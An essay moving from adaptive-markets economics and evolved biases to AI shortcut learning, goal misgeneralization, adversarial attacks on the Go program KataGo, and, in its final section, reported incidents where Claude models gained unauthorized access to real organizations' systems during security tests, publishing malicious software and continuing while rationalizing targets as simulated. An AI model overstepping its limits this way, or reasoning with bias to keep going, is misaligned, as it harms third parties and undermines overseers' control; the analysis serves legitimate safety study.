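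It is unclear how far the simulation applies to people. Its assumption about the environment has some support, because *The Importance of Noise Colour in Simulations of Evolutionary Systems* reports that slow variation contributes more than fast variation to most real environmental records. But the outcome also depends on other settings. In Whitehead and Richerson's runs, copying was less likely to take over if learning for oneself carried a smaller penalty, if the population was larger, or if individuals copied their parents. Collapse was also much less likely if individuals copied successful individuals instead of the majority.

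A separate simulation, described in Bullinaria's *Effect of Environmental Change Distribution on Artificial Life Simulations*, gave a different result on that last point. It followed populations of 200 individuals, each able to learn up to 100 useful or harmful behaviours, for up to 10 million simulated years. Reliance on copying led to collapse here too, but only at intermediate rates of change. Slow change did little harm, and under fast change individuals kept learning for themselves. The populations that collapsed were those that copied their best performers. Populations that copied at random almost always survived, because random copying worked less well and so individuals continued to learn for themselves.

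Bullinaria also found that red noise hardly mattered once the total amount of change was held constant. That weakens the account of a long calm followed by a shock, but the basic danger remains that copying can work well enough to eliminate the people who know anything first-hand. The historical evidence is thin. Whitehead and Richerson suggest that conformity contributed to the fall of the Maya and the Norse settlements in Greenland, but both societies faced several problems at once. Rendell found the idea plausible but told Dan Jones that researchers lacked the data on human behaviour to test such models.

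### How people learn whom to copy

Recent experiments suggest that people learn their way of copying others, which the simulations treat as inborn. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, ran six experiments with 1,941 participants, who chose repeatedly between coloured squares that paid out some of the time. In one experiment, participants could see what others had chosen. Some saw the majority favour the better square, and the rest saw the minority favour it.

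All participants then chose between two new colours that paid equally often. Of those who had earned more by following the majority, 92 percent followed it on the first of these choices, compared with 30 percent of those who had earned more by going against it. Schultner and colleagues explain this with a model in which people learn how much weight to give other people's choices in the same way as they learn which colour pays. This weight carries over to new situations, so a habit of copying can persist after conditions change even if it isn't genetic.

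The experiment does not show a misfire, because the new colours paid the same and participants lost nothing by following the majority. The results are also consistent with a slight inherited tendency to follow, since participants learned to follow the majority more thoroughly than they learned to go against it. But a tendency that a short computer game can reverse is unlikely to be the fixed conformity in Whitehead and Richerson's simulation.

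Other experiments cast doubt on whether people copy too much. According to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, several research groups have found that participants copy less than would maximize their earnings. Copying that is good for the individual may still be bad for the group, because someone has to try new things before others can copy them. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a 2026 article, explains that people can leave this work to others, so a group may explore too little even though every member is acting sensibly. Some experiments have found less exploration in groups, but the overall evidence is mixed.

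### Autumn 1998

Lo's 2004 paper on adaptive markets gives autumn 1998 as an example of one group of investors overwhelming another. Many investors pay extra for the bonds that are safest and easiest to sell. For years, hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for institutions and the wealthy) had profited from this by buying similar but less popular bonds, betting against the popular ones and waiting for the prices to converge. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and investors in many countries rushed into the safest bonds. The price gaps widened and the funds lost heavily. The best known of them, Long-Term Capital Management, survived only because 14 banks and brokers put in about $3.6 billion.

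Lo suggests that evolution shaped the preferences behind this demand for safety, and that they might be quite rational in other contexts. Fleeing when others flee is a good rule for an animal that has not yet seen the predator. But investors in 1998 had reasons to sell that had nothing to do with evolved preferences. Russia's default was new information that made other defaults seem more likely, and anyone who had just lost money there could bear less risk elsewhere.

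Borrowing forced others to sell. A hypothetical fund with $100 million of its own money might hold $2.5 billion of bonds, most of them bought with loans. If the bonds fall by 2 percent, the fund loses $50 million, half its own money. To restore its original ratio of debt to its own money, it must sell about $1.2 billion of bonds, nearly half its holdings. Those sales push prices down further, which forces other funds with similar bonds to sell too. The result looks like panicked herding, but it can happen even when every manager is calm.

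Showing that an old rule misfired would require finding investors with no debts, no recent losses and no clients demanding their money back, who sold anyway and did worse than similar investors who held on. American share prices returned to record levels before the end of November, so people who sold shares near the bottom would have done better to keep them. But they could not have known this in September, and a rule that gives up some gains for safety will look wasteful after any crisis that ends well.

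The hedge funds' rule fits the claim better than the rush for safety does. Betting that price gaps would close had worked because enough buyers were willing to close them, and in August there were no longer enough. The funds had learned the rule from a few good years, and rivals had copied it because it made money. Many of them therefore held the same bonds, so when one fund was forced to sell, others lost money. Even so, the rule may still have worked for funds that could wait. The banks that rescued Long-Term Capital Management eventually got their money back, which suggests that a fund with much less debt could have made the same bets and survived.

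## Whether a rule that once worked is irrational now

The hedge funds of 1998 followed a rule that had made them money for years, and it seems harsh to call their managers irrational for not foreseeing its failure. People often defend other biases in the same way. The full defence has four steps:

1. The rule worked in the environment where people acquired it.
2. The environment has changed.
3. Nobody could expect the people who follow the rule to adjust.
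4. So following the rule is not irrational.

Lo argues for the first two steps and leans towards the conclusion, since he prefers "maladaptive" to "irrational". His example in *Adaptive Markets and the New World Order* (Lo, 2012) is the fight-or-flight response, which speeds up reflexes and suppresses careful reasoning. It works very well in a street fight but can be disastrous in a financial crisis.

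### Explanations fitted after the fact

It is easy to claim that a biased rule once worked, because anyone who already knows the bias can usually imagine a past in which it would have helped. For example, people make two opposite mistakes about independent events such as spins of a roulette wheel. Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy expects a run to end, and someone who commits the hot hand fallacy expects it to continue. *Can evolution get us off the hook?* (Boudry, Vlerick and McKay, 2014) discusses evolutionary explanations of both. Steven Pinker defends the gambler's fallacy by pointing out that many natural events do become more likely the longer they have not happened, as sunshine may after five days of rain. Other researchers trace the hot hand fallacy to environments in which similar events come in clusters. Both kinds of environment surely existed, but since researchers can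 find a suitable one for either mistake, finding it does not test the explanation.

To answer this charge, a researcher would have to predict which events people will expect to continue and which they will expect to reverse, using evidence about the past that nobody chose to fit the bias, which might include rainfall records. The prediction would also have to differ from that of the rival theory that people simply learn from the weather they have lived through. That theory also predicts that people will expect whatever the local weather usually does, so the most useful cases would be those where the ancestral pattern differs from the recent one.

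The best-known attempt at such a prediction concerns medical tests. Samuels, Stich and Bishop describe in *Ending the Rationality Wars* how researchers asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School for the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test gives a false positive 5 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 people, about one will be ill and about 50 healthy people will test positive, so the answer is about 2 percent. Only 18 percent of the group came close to this, while 45 percent answered 95 percent.

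The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby reasoned that our ancestors encountered probabilities as counts, such as 3 successes in 20 attempts, not as percentages. An evolved ability to handle probability should therefore work best with counts. When they rewrote the problem with counts, 76 percent of participants got it right.

People did better with counts, as predicted, but counts also make the arithmetic easier, which could explain the improvement regardless of what people's ancestors encountered. The new wording also explained false positives more fully and stressed that the sample was random. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who founded the modern study of biases, had already found that people reason better about frequencies. Predictions about financial biases have not been more successful. If the endowment effect were an old human trait, the most isolated Hadza camps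 should have shown it, but they did not.

### Whether the market changed

Lo's account of recent investing is easier to check, because both environments left records. He argues that American markets and regulations were stable enough from the mid-1930s to the mid-2000s for two simple rules to work. One is buy-and-hold, or buying a wide range of shares and keeping them. The other is putting 60 percent of one's money in shares and 40 percent in bonds. According to Lo, someone investing for 10 to 20 years would have had similar returns and similar risk at almost any time in that period. This makes the period sound calmer than it was. His chart does not subtract inflation, and Malmendier and Nagel's *Depression Babies* treats the 1970s and early 1980s as a time of low returns.

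Lo thought this environment was ending. The standard deviation of annual share returns, which investors call volatility, is normally about 20 percent. If one ignores the bonds, a 60/40 portfolio then has a volatility of about 12 percent (0.6 × 20). In late 2008 the expected volatility of shares reached 80 percent, which raised the portfolio's to about 48 percent. Investors who had kept the same portfolio were now taking four times the risk they had chosen. Lo suggested that they choose a level of risk and adjust their holdings to keep it steady.

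The old rules have done well since 2010, when Lo's data end. From the start of 2011 to the end of 2025, shares in large American companies returned about 14 percent a year including dividends, compared with 9.9 percent in his figures for 1926 to 2010. A portfolio with 60 percent in those shares and 40 percent in American bonds, rebalanced every year, returned between 9 and 10 percent. Its worst year was 2022, when shares lost about 18 percent and bonds about 13 percent. That year fits Lo's warning that diversification had become harder to achieve, since investors hold bonds partly to cushion a fall in shares.

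Fifteen good years don't prove that nothing had changed, and a fund that adjusted to volatility might have done better still. Lo reported in his 2017 book that such a fund had beaten buy-and-hold. In *Lo and Behold*, a review of the book, the economist Charles Goodhart (2018) doubts that this would work for everyone, because many funds following the same rule would make both prices and volatility swing more widely. Still, buy-and-hold has not misfired the way egg-laying on asphalt has. An investor who gave up on shares at the start of 2011 because the environment had changed would have missed a sevenfold rise.

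A structural change in an economy is harder to recognize than a new road beside a creek. Goodhart notes that it is seldom easy to tell quickly whether a shock will pass or the structure has changed. People also create much of the financial environment themselves. Regulators write rules after each crisis, and traders look for ways around them. An investor's rule can therefore help cause the change that makes it fail, as the popularity of the hedge funds' bet did in 1998.

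### Whether investors adjust

The difficulty of recognizing a shift supports the third step, since it is unfair to blame an investor for missing a change that experts still dispute. But how well people adjust is also an empirical question, and the answer depends on how much practice they get.

People who trade often can lose a bias. List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, studied the endowment effect in two working markets and found that it faded as people gained experience. The traders who no longer showed a significant effect made six or more trades a month and had typically done so for several years. Experience might not have been the cause, because people who part easily with their possessions may trade more. In a later field experiment, *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies? The Case of Exogenous Market Experience* (List, 2011), the experimenter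 provided the trading experience himself, and it was enough to remove the usual gap between what people would pay for a thing and what they would accept to give it up.

What these traders learn is less clear. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, distinguish uncertainty about which item one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself. They suspected that uncertainty about trading mattered more, and found that people forced to swap in earlier rounds were no longer reluctant to swap later. On this reading, List's traders became comfortable with exchange but may still have weighed losses as heavily as before.

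Savers get much less practice, because a working life contains only a few long rises and falls in the market. Malmendier and Nagel tested whether the returns people had lived through affected their willingness to take risks. Using American household surveys going back to the 1960s, they averaged the yearly returns on shares since the birth of each household's head, and estimated from the data how much weight to give recent years. Households that had lived through higher returns were more willing to take financial risks and more likely to own shares, and those that did own shares put more of their money into them. These differences remained after they controlled for age, income, wealth and survey year. The published version of *Depression Babies* (2011) adds that people who had experienced low returns were more pessimistic about future ones.

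The estimated weights roughly follow a simple rule. For a 30-year-old, last year counts 29 times as much as the first year of life, the year before counts 28 times as much, and so on. These weights add up to 435, so last year makes up 29/435, or 6.7 percent, of the average. Shares lost about 36 percent after inflation in 2008, compared with an average gain of 8.2 percent since 1871. The crash therefore lowered a 30-year-old's experienced return by about 3 percentage points (0.067 × 44.2), but a 60-year-old's by only 1.5. Malmendier and Nagel estimate that, other things being equal, this would cut the share of 30-year-olds who own stocks by about 6 points and the share of 60-year-olds by about 3. The effect fades slowly, with 2008 still making up 3.8 percent of the younger person's average at age 40 and 1.7 percent at age 60.

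These investors do adjust, but to a poor sample. Giving recent years more weight would make sense if old data had become obsolete, but then it would be obsolete for investors of every age. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old who buy the same fund on the same day will earn the same return from it next year, and both can look up the record since 1871. They may have good reasons to take different amounts of risk, but their ages give them no reason to expect different returns from the fund.

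Cordes and Dierkes (2017), in *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, found that among people who grew up in West Germany, the economic growth they had lived through predicted whether they owned shares, but among people who grew up in East Germany it did not. Perhaps people need to grow up with markets before they draw lessons about shares from the state of the economy.

Investors as a group don't seem to learn steadily either. In an efficient market, the correlation between last month's return and this month's should be close to zero. In a 2004 paper, Lo calculated this correlation for American shares from 1871 to 2003, using a moving five-year window. It rose and fell throughout without settling towards zero, and by this measure the market was less efficient in the early 1990s than in parts of the 1950s.

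Some of that movement is noise. A five-year window contains 60 monthly returns, so even if the true correlation were always zero, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.13 (1/√60) and would often be as far as 0.2 from zero. Neighbouring windows also share 59 of their 60 months, which turns random errors into smooth waves that look like cycles. Lo's chart is evidence against the idea that markets become steadily more efficient as they age, but it is much weaker evidence that efficiency rose and fell because investors were adapting.

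### Whether the adaptive markets hypothesis could be wrong

Critics complain that the adaptive markets hypothesis can explain any outcome. If the correlation had settled at zero, Lo could have said that investors had adapted to a stable environment. Since it did not settle, he can say that the environment kept changing. Similarly, he can say that people have learned if their biases fade, and that they have not had time to learn if their biases persist.

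Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis is hard to test, partly because it treats an efficient market as what a market becomes when its environment stops changing, so evidence of efficiency can't count against it. Evidence that individuals are irrational doesn't settle the matter either. The efficient markets hypothesis doesn't require everyone to be rational, only that enough clear-headed traders correct the price, according to a City Journal review of Lo's 2017 book.

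Lo does make some testable claims. He expects a new market to be less efficient than one that has existed for decades, and a profitable strategy to earn less as more people adopt it. In theory, investors should also earn more for taking more risk, but the returns and volatility of American shares from 1930 to 2010 had a correlation of about −0.6 over five-year windows. Lo's explanation is that a jump in volatility frightens investors into selling, which pushes prices down.

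An older explanation is that when a company's shares fall, its debts grow relative to its value, which makes the shares riskier. Lo replies that the pattern is even stronger among companies with no debt. That is a good answer to the debt explanation, but it doesn't rule out others. Calm investors will also pay less for shares when they learn that the shares have become riskier. Goodhart adds that many people who sell in a crash have no choice, and that neither he nor Lo knows how much of the selling comes from panic. The data are also more limited than they seem, since 80 years contain only 16 separate five-year periods.

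The complaint therefore applies to the hypothesis as a general outlook, but not to every claim Lo draws from it. In a convincing test, researchers would first measure the environment, for example how many funds follow a strategy and how much those funds have borrowed, and then predict when the strategy will stop being profitable. Inferring that the environment has changed from the strategy's failure alone would not test the hypothesis.

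### What ecological rationality measures

Even if the first three steps were sound, the conclusion would depend on what "irrational" means. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that logic and probability theory are not the only standards of rationality. He and Peter Todd call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of an environment.

One of Gigerenzer's examples is to assume that a city you recognize is larger than one you don't. This rule can make ignorance useful. Suppose a visitor has heard of 10 of a country's 20 largest cities. In pairs where she recognizes only one city, the rule is right 80 percent of the time. In pairs where she recognizes both, her other knowledge makes her right 60 percent of the time, and in pairs where she recognizes neither, she guesses and is right half the time. Over all 190 pairs, she is right 68 percent of the time.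 A local who has heard of every city, and whose other knowledge is no better, can never use the rule and is right only 60 percent of the time. In an experiment, Americans did better than Germans at comparing German cities.

The rule works as long as larger cities are better known. It fails when something else makes a name familiar, which is why advertisers can profit by promoting a brand instead of improving the product. In another experiment, people saw a list of unknown names and the next day mistook them for the names of famous people.

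This standard does not support the excuse. A heuristic is ecologically rational only relative to a particular environment, so one that suited a past environment but fails in today's is not ecologically rational now. Samuels and colleagues use a related distinction, which they take from Dan Sperber. The proper domain of a mental mechanism is the information it evolved to process, and its actual domain is all the information that can trigger it now. The proper domain of a mayfly's sense of polarized light is light reflected from water, but its actual domain also includes light reflected from roads. The excuse uses success in the proper domain to defend behaviour in the actual domain.

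Samuels and colleagues argue that much of the dispute over human rationality comes from ignoring such distinctions. Evolutionary psychologists say our reasoning works well on the problems it evolved to solve. Kahneman, Tversky and their followers say it often goes wrong on problems we face now. Both can be right, and both sides accept more of the other's findings than their rhetoric suggests. Gigerenzer, for instance, has shown that doctors make better diagnoses when they restate probabilities as counts, which implies that their earlier reasoning was flawed.

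One real disagreement is about whether people make a mistake when they estimate the probability that a particular person has a disease. Gigerenzer has argued that if probability means how often something happens in a class of cases, the probability for one person is meaningless, so no answer can violate probability theory. Samuels and colleagues reply that people who give a number would still be making a mistake, because the right response would be to say that the question makes no sense.

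People may not look more rational if we judge them by whether they achieve their own goals instead of by formal rules. Polonioli (2015), in *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?*, agrees that we should use this standard but presents evidence that people often fail by it too. The American households that traded most in the 1990s are a good example, assuming they wanted to make money.

### The process, the rule and the person

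Boudry and colleagues object to excusing people because the rule they follow once worked, since this gives them credit that belongs to evolution. An evolved rule can be clever without making its user clever, just as a spider deserves no credit for the geometry of its web. By the same reasoning, a good evolutionary explanation for a foolish belief doesn't make the believer less foolish. They are mainly concerned with beliefs, but the point also applies to choices.

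Boudry and colleagues use the gambler's fallacy as their test case. Someone watching an unfamiliar machine release black and white balls may reasonably look for a pattern, but an experienced gambler has all the evidence he needs to know that past spins of a fair roulette wheel don't affect the next one. Many gamblers feel that a number is due and ignore the feeling, so it can clearly be ignored. Pinker says that the gambler's fallacy is rarely a fallacy in a world without casinos. Boudry and colleagues reply that it is still a fallacy where casinos exist.

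Some apparent errors can be defended without appealing to evolutionary history, because they were never errors given what people had reason to believe. Doctors who ignore how common a disease is in the general population may be right to do so, because their patients come to them with symptoms and so are not a random sample. When Gigerenzer had people draw cases blindly from an urn, so that they could see the sample was random, they did take the overall rate into account.

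The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West have stressed that a rule that serves the genes may not serve the person who carries them. A bee that stings an intruder dies, but its genes survive in the sisters it protects. In a milder case from Brennan and Lo's model, when individuals share the same risks, matching the odds preserves the lineage but gives each individual fewer offspring on average. Someone who cared about their own results therefore had little reason to match the odds, even in the environment that favoured it.

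The excuse runs together three judgements, which can come apart:

| Case | The process that made the rule | The rule today | The person or animal using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mayfly lays eggs on asphalt | Selection fitted the rule to water | Kills the eggs | Can't reason about it, so neither rational nor irrational |
| A gambler bets on a number that is "due" on a wheel he knows to be fair | Probably fitted the rule to events that do come due | Useless at roulette | Irrational |
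| Someone looks for a pattern in an unfamiliar machine | Probably the same process | May or may not work | Reasonable until the evidence points the other way |
| A saver avoids shares for decades after a crash | Learning from experience, which is usually sound | Has been expensive since 2008 | Depends on what they knew about the longer record and how much risk they could afford |

People can also act too quickly for the question of rationality to arise. Boudry and colleagues note that fielders catch a ball by running so that its angle in their view stays constant, usually without knowing it, and they consider such automatic behaviour neither rational nor irrational. A trader's reflexive reaction to a falling price may belong in the same category. But the City Journal review points out that traders mostly carry out decisions that others have made in offices and meetings, sometimes over days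 or weeks. Decisions made that slowly aren't reflexes, so they can still be judged irrational.

A rule's past success is a reason to keep using it only for someone who has seen that success, because then it is evidence. People who had no way of knowing better are excused whether or not the rule ever worked, and people who could have known better aren't excused by their ancestors' success with it. The hedge fund managers of 1998 had watched their rule work, which gave them a reason to keep using it. Nobody has that kind of reason to act on an inherited fear. The managers had much less reason to borrow so heavily, because a few good years are weak evidence of how bad a rare bad month can be.

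## Shortcuts that AI systems learn in training and how they fail

Training data, like the hedge funds' few good years, may contain no case where a good rule and a bad one give different results. Suppose a developer trains a program to pick out photographs of insects. Every insect in the training photographs sits on leaves, and none of the other photographs contain leaves. A rule based on insects and a rule based on leaves will both label every training photograph correctly. They give different answers only when the program is shown a beetle on a kitchen table, or a bush with nothing on it. The leaf rule is a shortcut, meaning a rule that an AI system learned because it scored well in training, but not the one its developers intended.

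### Why several rules can tie

Suppose the program knows only ten yes-or-no facts about each picture, which can combine in 1,024 ways. If the training data cover 1,000 of these combinations, about 17 million rules (2 to the power of 24) label all 1,000 correctly and differ only in how they label the other 24. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes the general point that vastly more rules fit a finite set of data than would work best in the world at large. Adding more photographs of insects on leaves would not help, because a rule that detects leaves would still score as well as one that detects insects.

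Something besides the score must then decide which rule the program learns. Neural networks, the programs with many adjustable numbers behind most current AI, tend to learn simple rules. A green background, for example, may be simpler to detect than the outline of a beetle. This tendency often helps, because simple rules often hold in new cases, but it does harm when the simplest rule that fits the data relies on a coincidence.

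Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested which rule agents (AI systems that choose actions) learn when several rules fit their training equally well. They trained agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. An agent could do this perfectly by looking for red things, for crosses, or only for red crosses. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze, for example a red ring and a black cross, and recorded which one the agent reached first. Agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Each agent's choices were also mostly consistent across pairs. Brown and Young used some of these choices to score every object, and the scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

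They also trained 96 agents on one object and then on another. Afterwards, the agents still favoured features of the first object, even those the second lacked. If both objects were crosses, the agents favoured crosses more strongly, and the second object's colour less, than they otherwise would have. A shortcut from early training can therefore survive later training and interfere with learning a better rule. The mazes were deliberately simple, but developers also train language models in several stages.

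### Losing skill and pursuing the wrong goal

When conditions differ from those in training, an AI system can perform badly, as when a robot that learned to walk on carpet falls over on ice. It can also remain skilled but pursue something its developers did not want, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Here "goal" means what the system's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not the system wants anything.

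Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known example in 2022, using a video game called CoinRun in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles but often ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned something closer to reaching the end.

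The two failures call for different remedies. More practice at jumping would make the CoinRun agent better at reaching the wrong place. But the two can overlap. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent that sets its own targets must judge whether it can reach them. Misjudging this is partly a failure of skill, but it also leads the agent to a bad target.

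Developers could catch some shortcuts before the environment shifts if they could read the rule a system has learned. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trained agents whose rule is a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests on the input. When the goal was always in the same corner during training, a reader could find the shortcut by inspecting the tree. Large neural networks are much harder to read.

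### How rare the telling cases can be

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) formalises the problem by comparing the true goal, which the developers intended, with a proxy goal that usually calls for the same behaviour. In some situations, any agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also pursues the true goal perfectly, so nothing discourages the proxy. In others, called distinguishing situations, an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall more than some amount C short of the best possible score on the true goal.

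Situations that distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In CoinRun, α was 0.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training, being imperfect, maximizes the average score only to within a tolerance ε. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in ordinary situations and at most 1 point in each distinguishing one, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can produce this agent, and in deployment it can lose more than βC on average.

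For example, suppose 1 percent of training situations and 90 percent of deployment situations are distinguishing, and the proxy agent loses 0.8 points in each. Its average loss per situation is 0.008 points in training, which is easy to miss, and 0.72 points in deployment. The theorem shows only that such a failure is possible, because it does not model which acceptable agent will result from training.

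The proposed remedy is to base training on regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score in the same situation. In minimax regret training, an adversary (a second program) looks for the situations where the agent's regret is largest, and the agent practises on those. The adversary would pick the distinguishing situations, where the proxy agent's average loss is 0.8 points and easy to detect. In the simplest version of the model, some agent has zero regret in every situation. Training to within ε of that ideal therefore guarantees an average loss of at most ε in any mixture of the situations the adversary can choose from, including the mixture in deployment.

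Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. They varied α from one level in 100,000 to one in ten, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random, needed a surprisingly large share of them:

| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
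| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents did well on the usual levels and pursued the proxy on the others. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2 percent was enough in CoinRun, but they had not tried smaller shares.

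In the corner maze, every version of regret-based training succeeded when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. The best version could edit levels and was given the highest possible score in each. It performed well in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But developers rarely know the highest possible score. In the keys maze, the version that could edit levels did worse than ordinary training when that score had to be estimated from the agent's own best results. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so an agent seldom opens many by luck, and the estimate is lower than what a better agent could achieve.

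The method also needs distinguishing levels. An adversary that can only replay existing levels doesn't help when α is 0, but one that can edit levels to create distinguishing ones may still succeed. Someone must also score those levels correctly, which is easy when the goal is to reach the cheese but not for every goal.

### When nobody can score the telling cases

Suppose a company trains an AI system to say whether computer code is correct, using a human engineer's verdicts. All the training examples are simple enough for the engineer to judge correctly. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct, or it could learn to predict what the engineer would say. The two rules give the same answer on every training example and differ only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice. The company can't add correctly labeled examples of such code to the training data,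 because it doesn't know the correct labels.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use this example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and prove a general result about it. They call training ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviors are best for both goals under every training condition. Suppose a training method may produce any agent that performs best in training. If training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a very different one, the method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal under new conditions.

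In the proof, an agent that behaves perfectly for one goal also behaves perfectly for the other until conditions change. Correct feedback is therefore the same for both goals, and no amount of it can distinguish them. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no method relying only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee that an AI system honestly reports what it believes.

The result shows what is possible, without giving a probability. Brown and Young's agents show that real training favours some rules over others even when their training scores are tied, so it might favour honesty. But it might equally favour predicting the engineer, and we could not tell which from the training score.

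Mistakes in the feedback make the problem worse. If the engineer makes errors in training that follow a pattern the system can learn, a system that predicts the engineer, errors included, will outscore one that reports the truth rather than tie with it. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but suggest that developers might also use methods for examining a system's internal workings to provide feedback.

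### Superhuman Go programs

The agents in the mazes kept their skill but pursued the wrong goal, whereas Go programs can lose the skill itself. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and, on average, plays far better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The new program won 97 percent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, though it plays so poorly otherwise that amateurs can beat it. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captured the ring. KataGo misjudged how safe the ring was. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to do this without a computer and beat several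 superhuman programs.

KataGo's moves were still aimed at winning, so the failure was in its judgement and not its goal. In the Go forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, lightvector, who develops KataGo, wrote that the programs all share one mistaken rule for deciding whether a group of stones will survive. RobertJasiek objected that nobody had found such a rule inside the networks, so the claim was a guess based on their behaviour.

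Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), and newly trained opponents beat all of them. KataGo's developer had already tried one of these defences, starting a small share of KataGo's practice games (0.08 percent at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions containing such rings. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original opponent. But Tseng and colleagues then trained that opponent further, with 8 percent of the computation used for the defence, and the opponent won 92 percent of its games. After the developer added examples of the new attacks to the training, another opponent won 56 percent of its games, even though KataGo was searching much more deeply before each move.

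The small share of practice games is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it may have been too low, as it would have been for ordinary training in the mazes. In the next defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against an opponent and the opponent then trained to beat the new KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its practice games against the latest opponent. It learned to beat every earlier opponent, but the last one still won 42 percent of games against KataGo using deep search.

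A new opponent, trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the defended KataGo, won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move, more than it needs for superhuman play. At 4,096 steps the same opponent won only 4 percent, so the defence had some effect. Nearly all the winning attacks were variations on the ring. A human who understands one variation can easily deal with the others, but KataGo apparently had to learn each separately.

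For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the blind spot came from KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. They replaced it with a transformer. The new program reached the level of top human players but still lost 78 percent of its games to an opponent trained against it. The researchers now suspect that self-play caused the blind spot. A program that only plays copies of itself may encounter few games in which its way of judging rings fails.

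Regret-based training would in theory deal with this, because the adversary would keep presenting whatever KataGo handles worst. The nine rounds resembled that procedure, which is demanding in practice. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, and nine rounds still did not cover every variation.

### Claude models that acted against real systems

The failures in mazes and Go happened in games where researchers could see exactly what had changed. Harder cases come from Anthropic's Claude AI models. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests.

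The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find hidden information. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected, and nothing in the instructions limited where they could search. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software and reached a security company's live database.

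Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) described the three incidents known at the time as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It argued that the models had been misinformed and mistook real systems for parts of the exercise. It also noted that the newest of the three models stopped when it recognized that a target was real.

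Many of the tasks that Claude models train on are simulations, where an aggressive action harms nobody. A shortcut such as "when in doubt, treat this as a simulation" would be right nearly every time in training and would fail on the open internet. Anthropic suggests that this kind of training may bias its models towards assuming a simulation. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training tasks, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions on the ground that the setting was simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning correctly that the setting was simulated.

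Mythos 5 even took the 2026 date on the real systems' clocks as evidence that someone had staged the environment. A model learns from text that ends some time before people use it, so the correct date can look wrong if the model treats the period of its training data as the present.

### Biased reasoning and recklessness

The September assessment withdrew much of the July explanation. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. After further tests, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify continuing the task, and had recklessly continued even when this could do harm.

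The evidence of bias comes from comparing how Mythos 5 interpreted the same results during the incident and in isolation. When Anthropic showed each result on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion for only three results, about 1 percent. It had described most of the others as simulated and had not addressed whether the rest were real. The model could evidently recognize signs that a system was real, so an inability to do so can't alone explain its behavior during the incident.

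Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its harmful plan, it acknowledged that it might be in up to 88 percent of its answers. About 180 steps later, the figure had fallen to about 15 percent, even though the evidence that the systems were real had grown.

To find out what drove the model's actions, Anthropic edited what it had just seen at chosen points in the record and reran it from there, a method called resampling. When Anthropic added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But the model went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. If it had been acting because it thought the target was simulated, doubting this should have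 made it go ahead less often.

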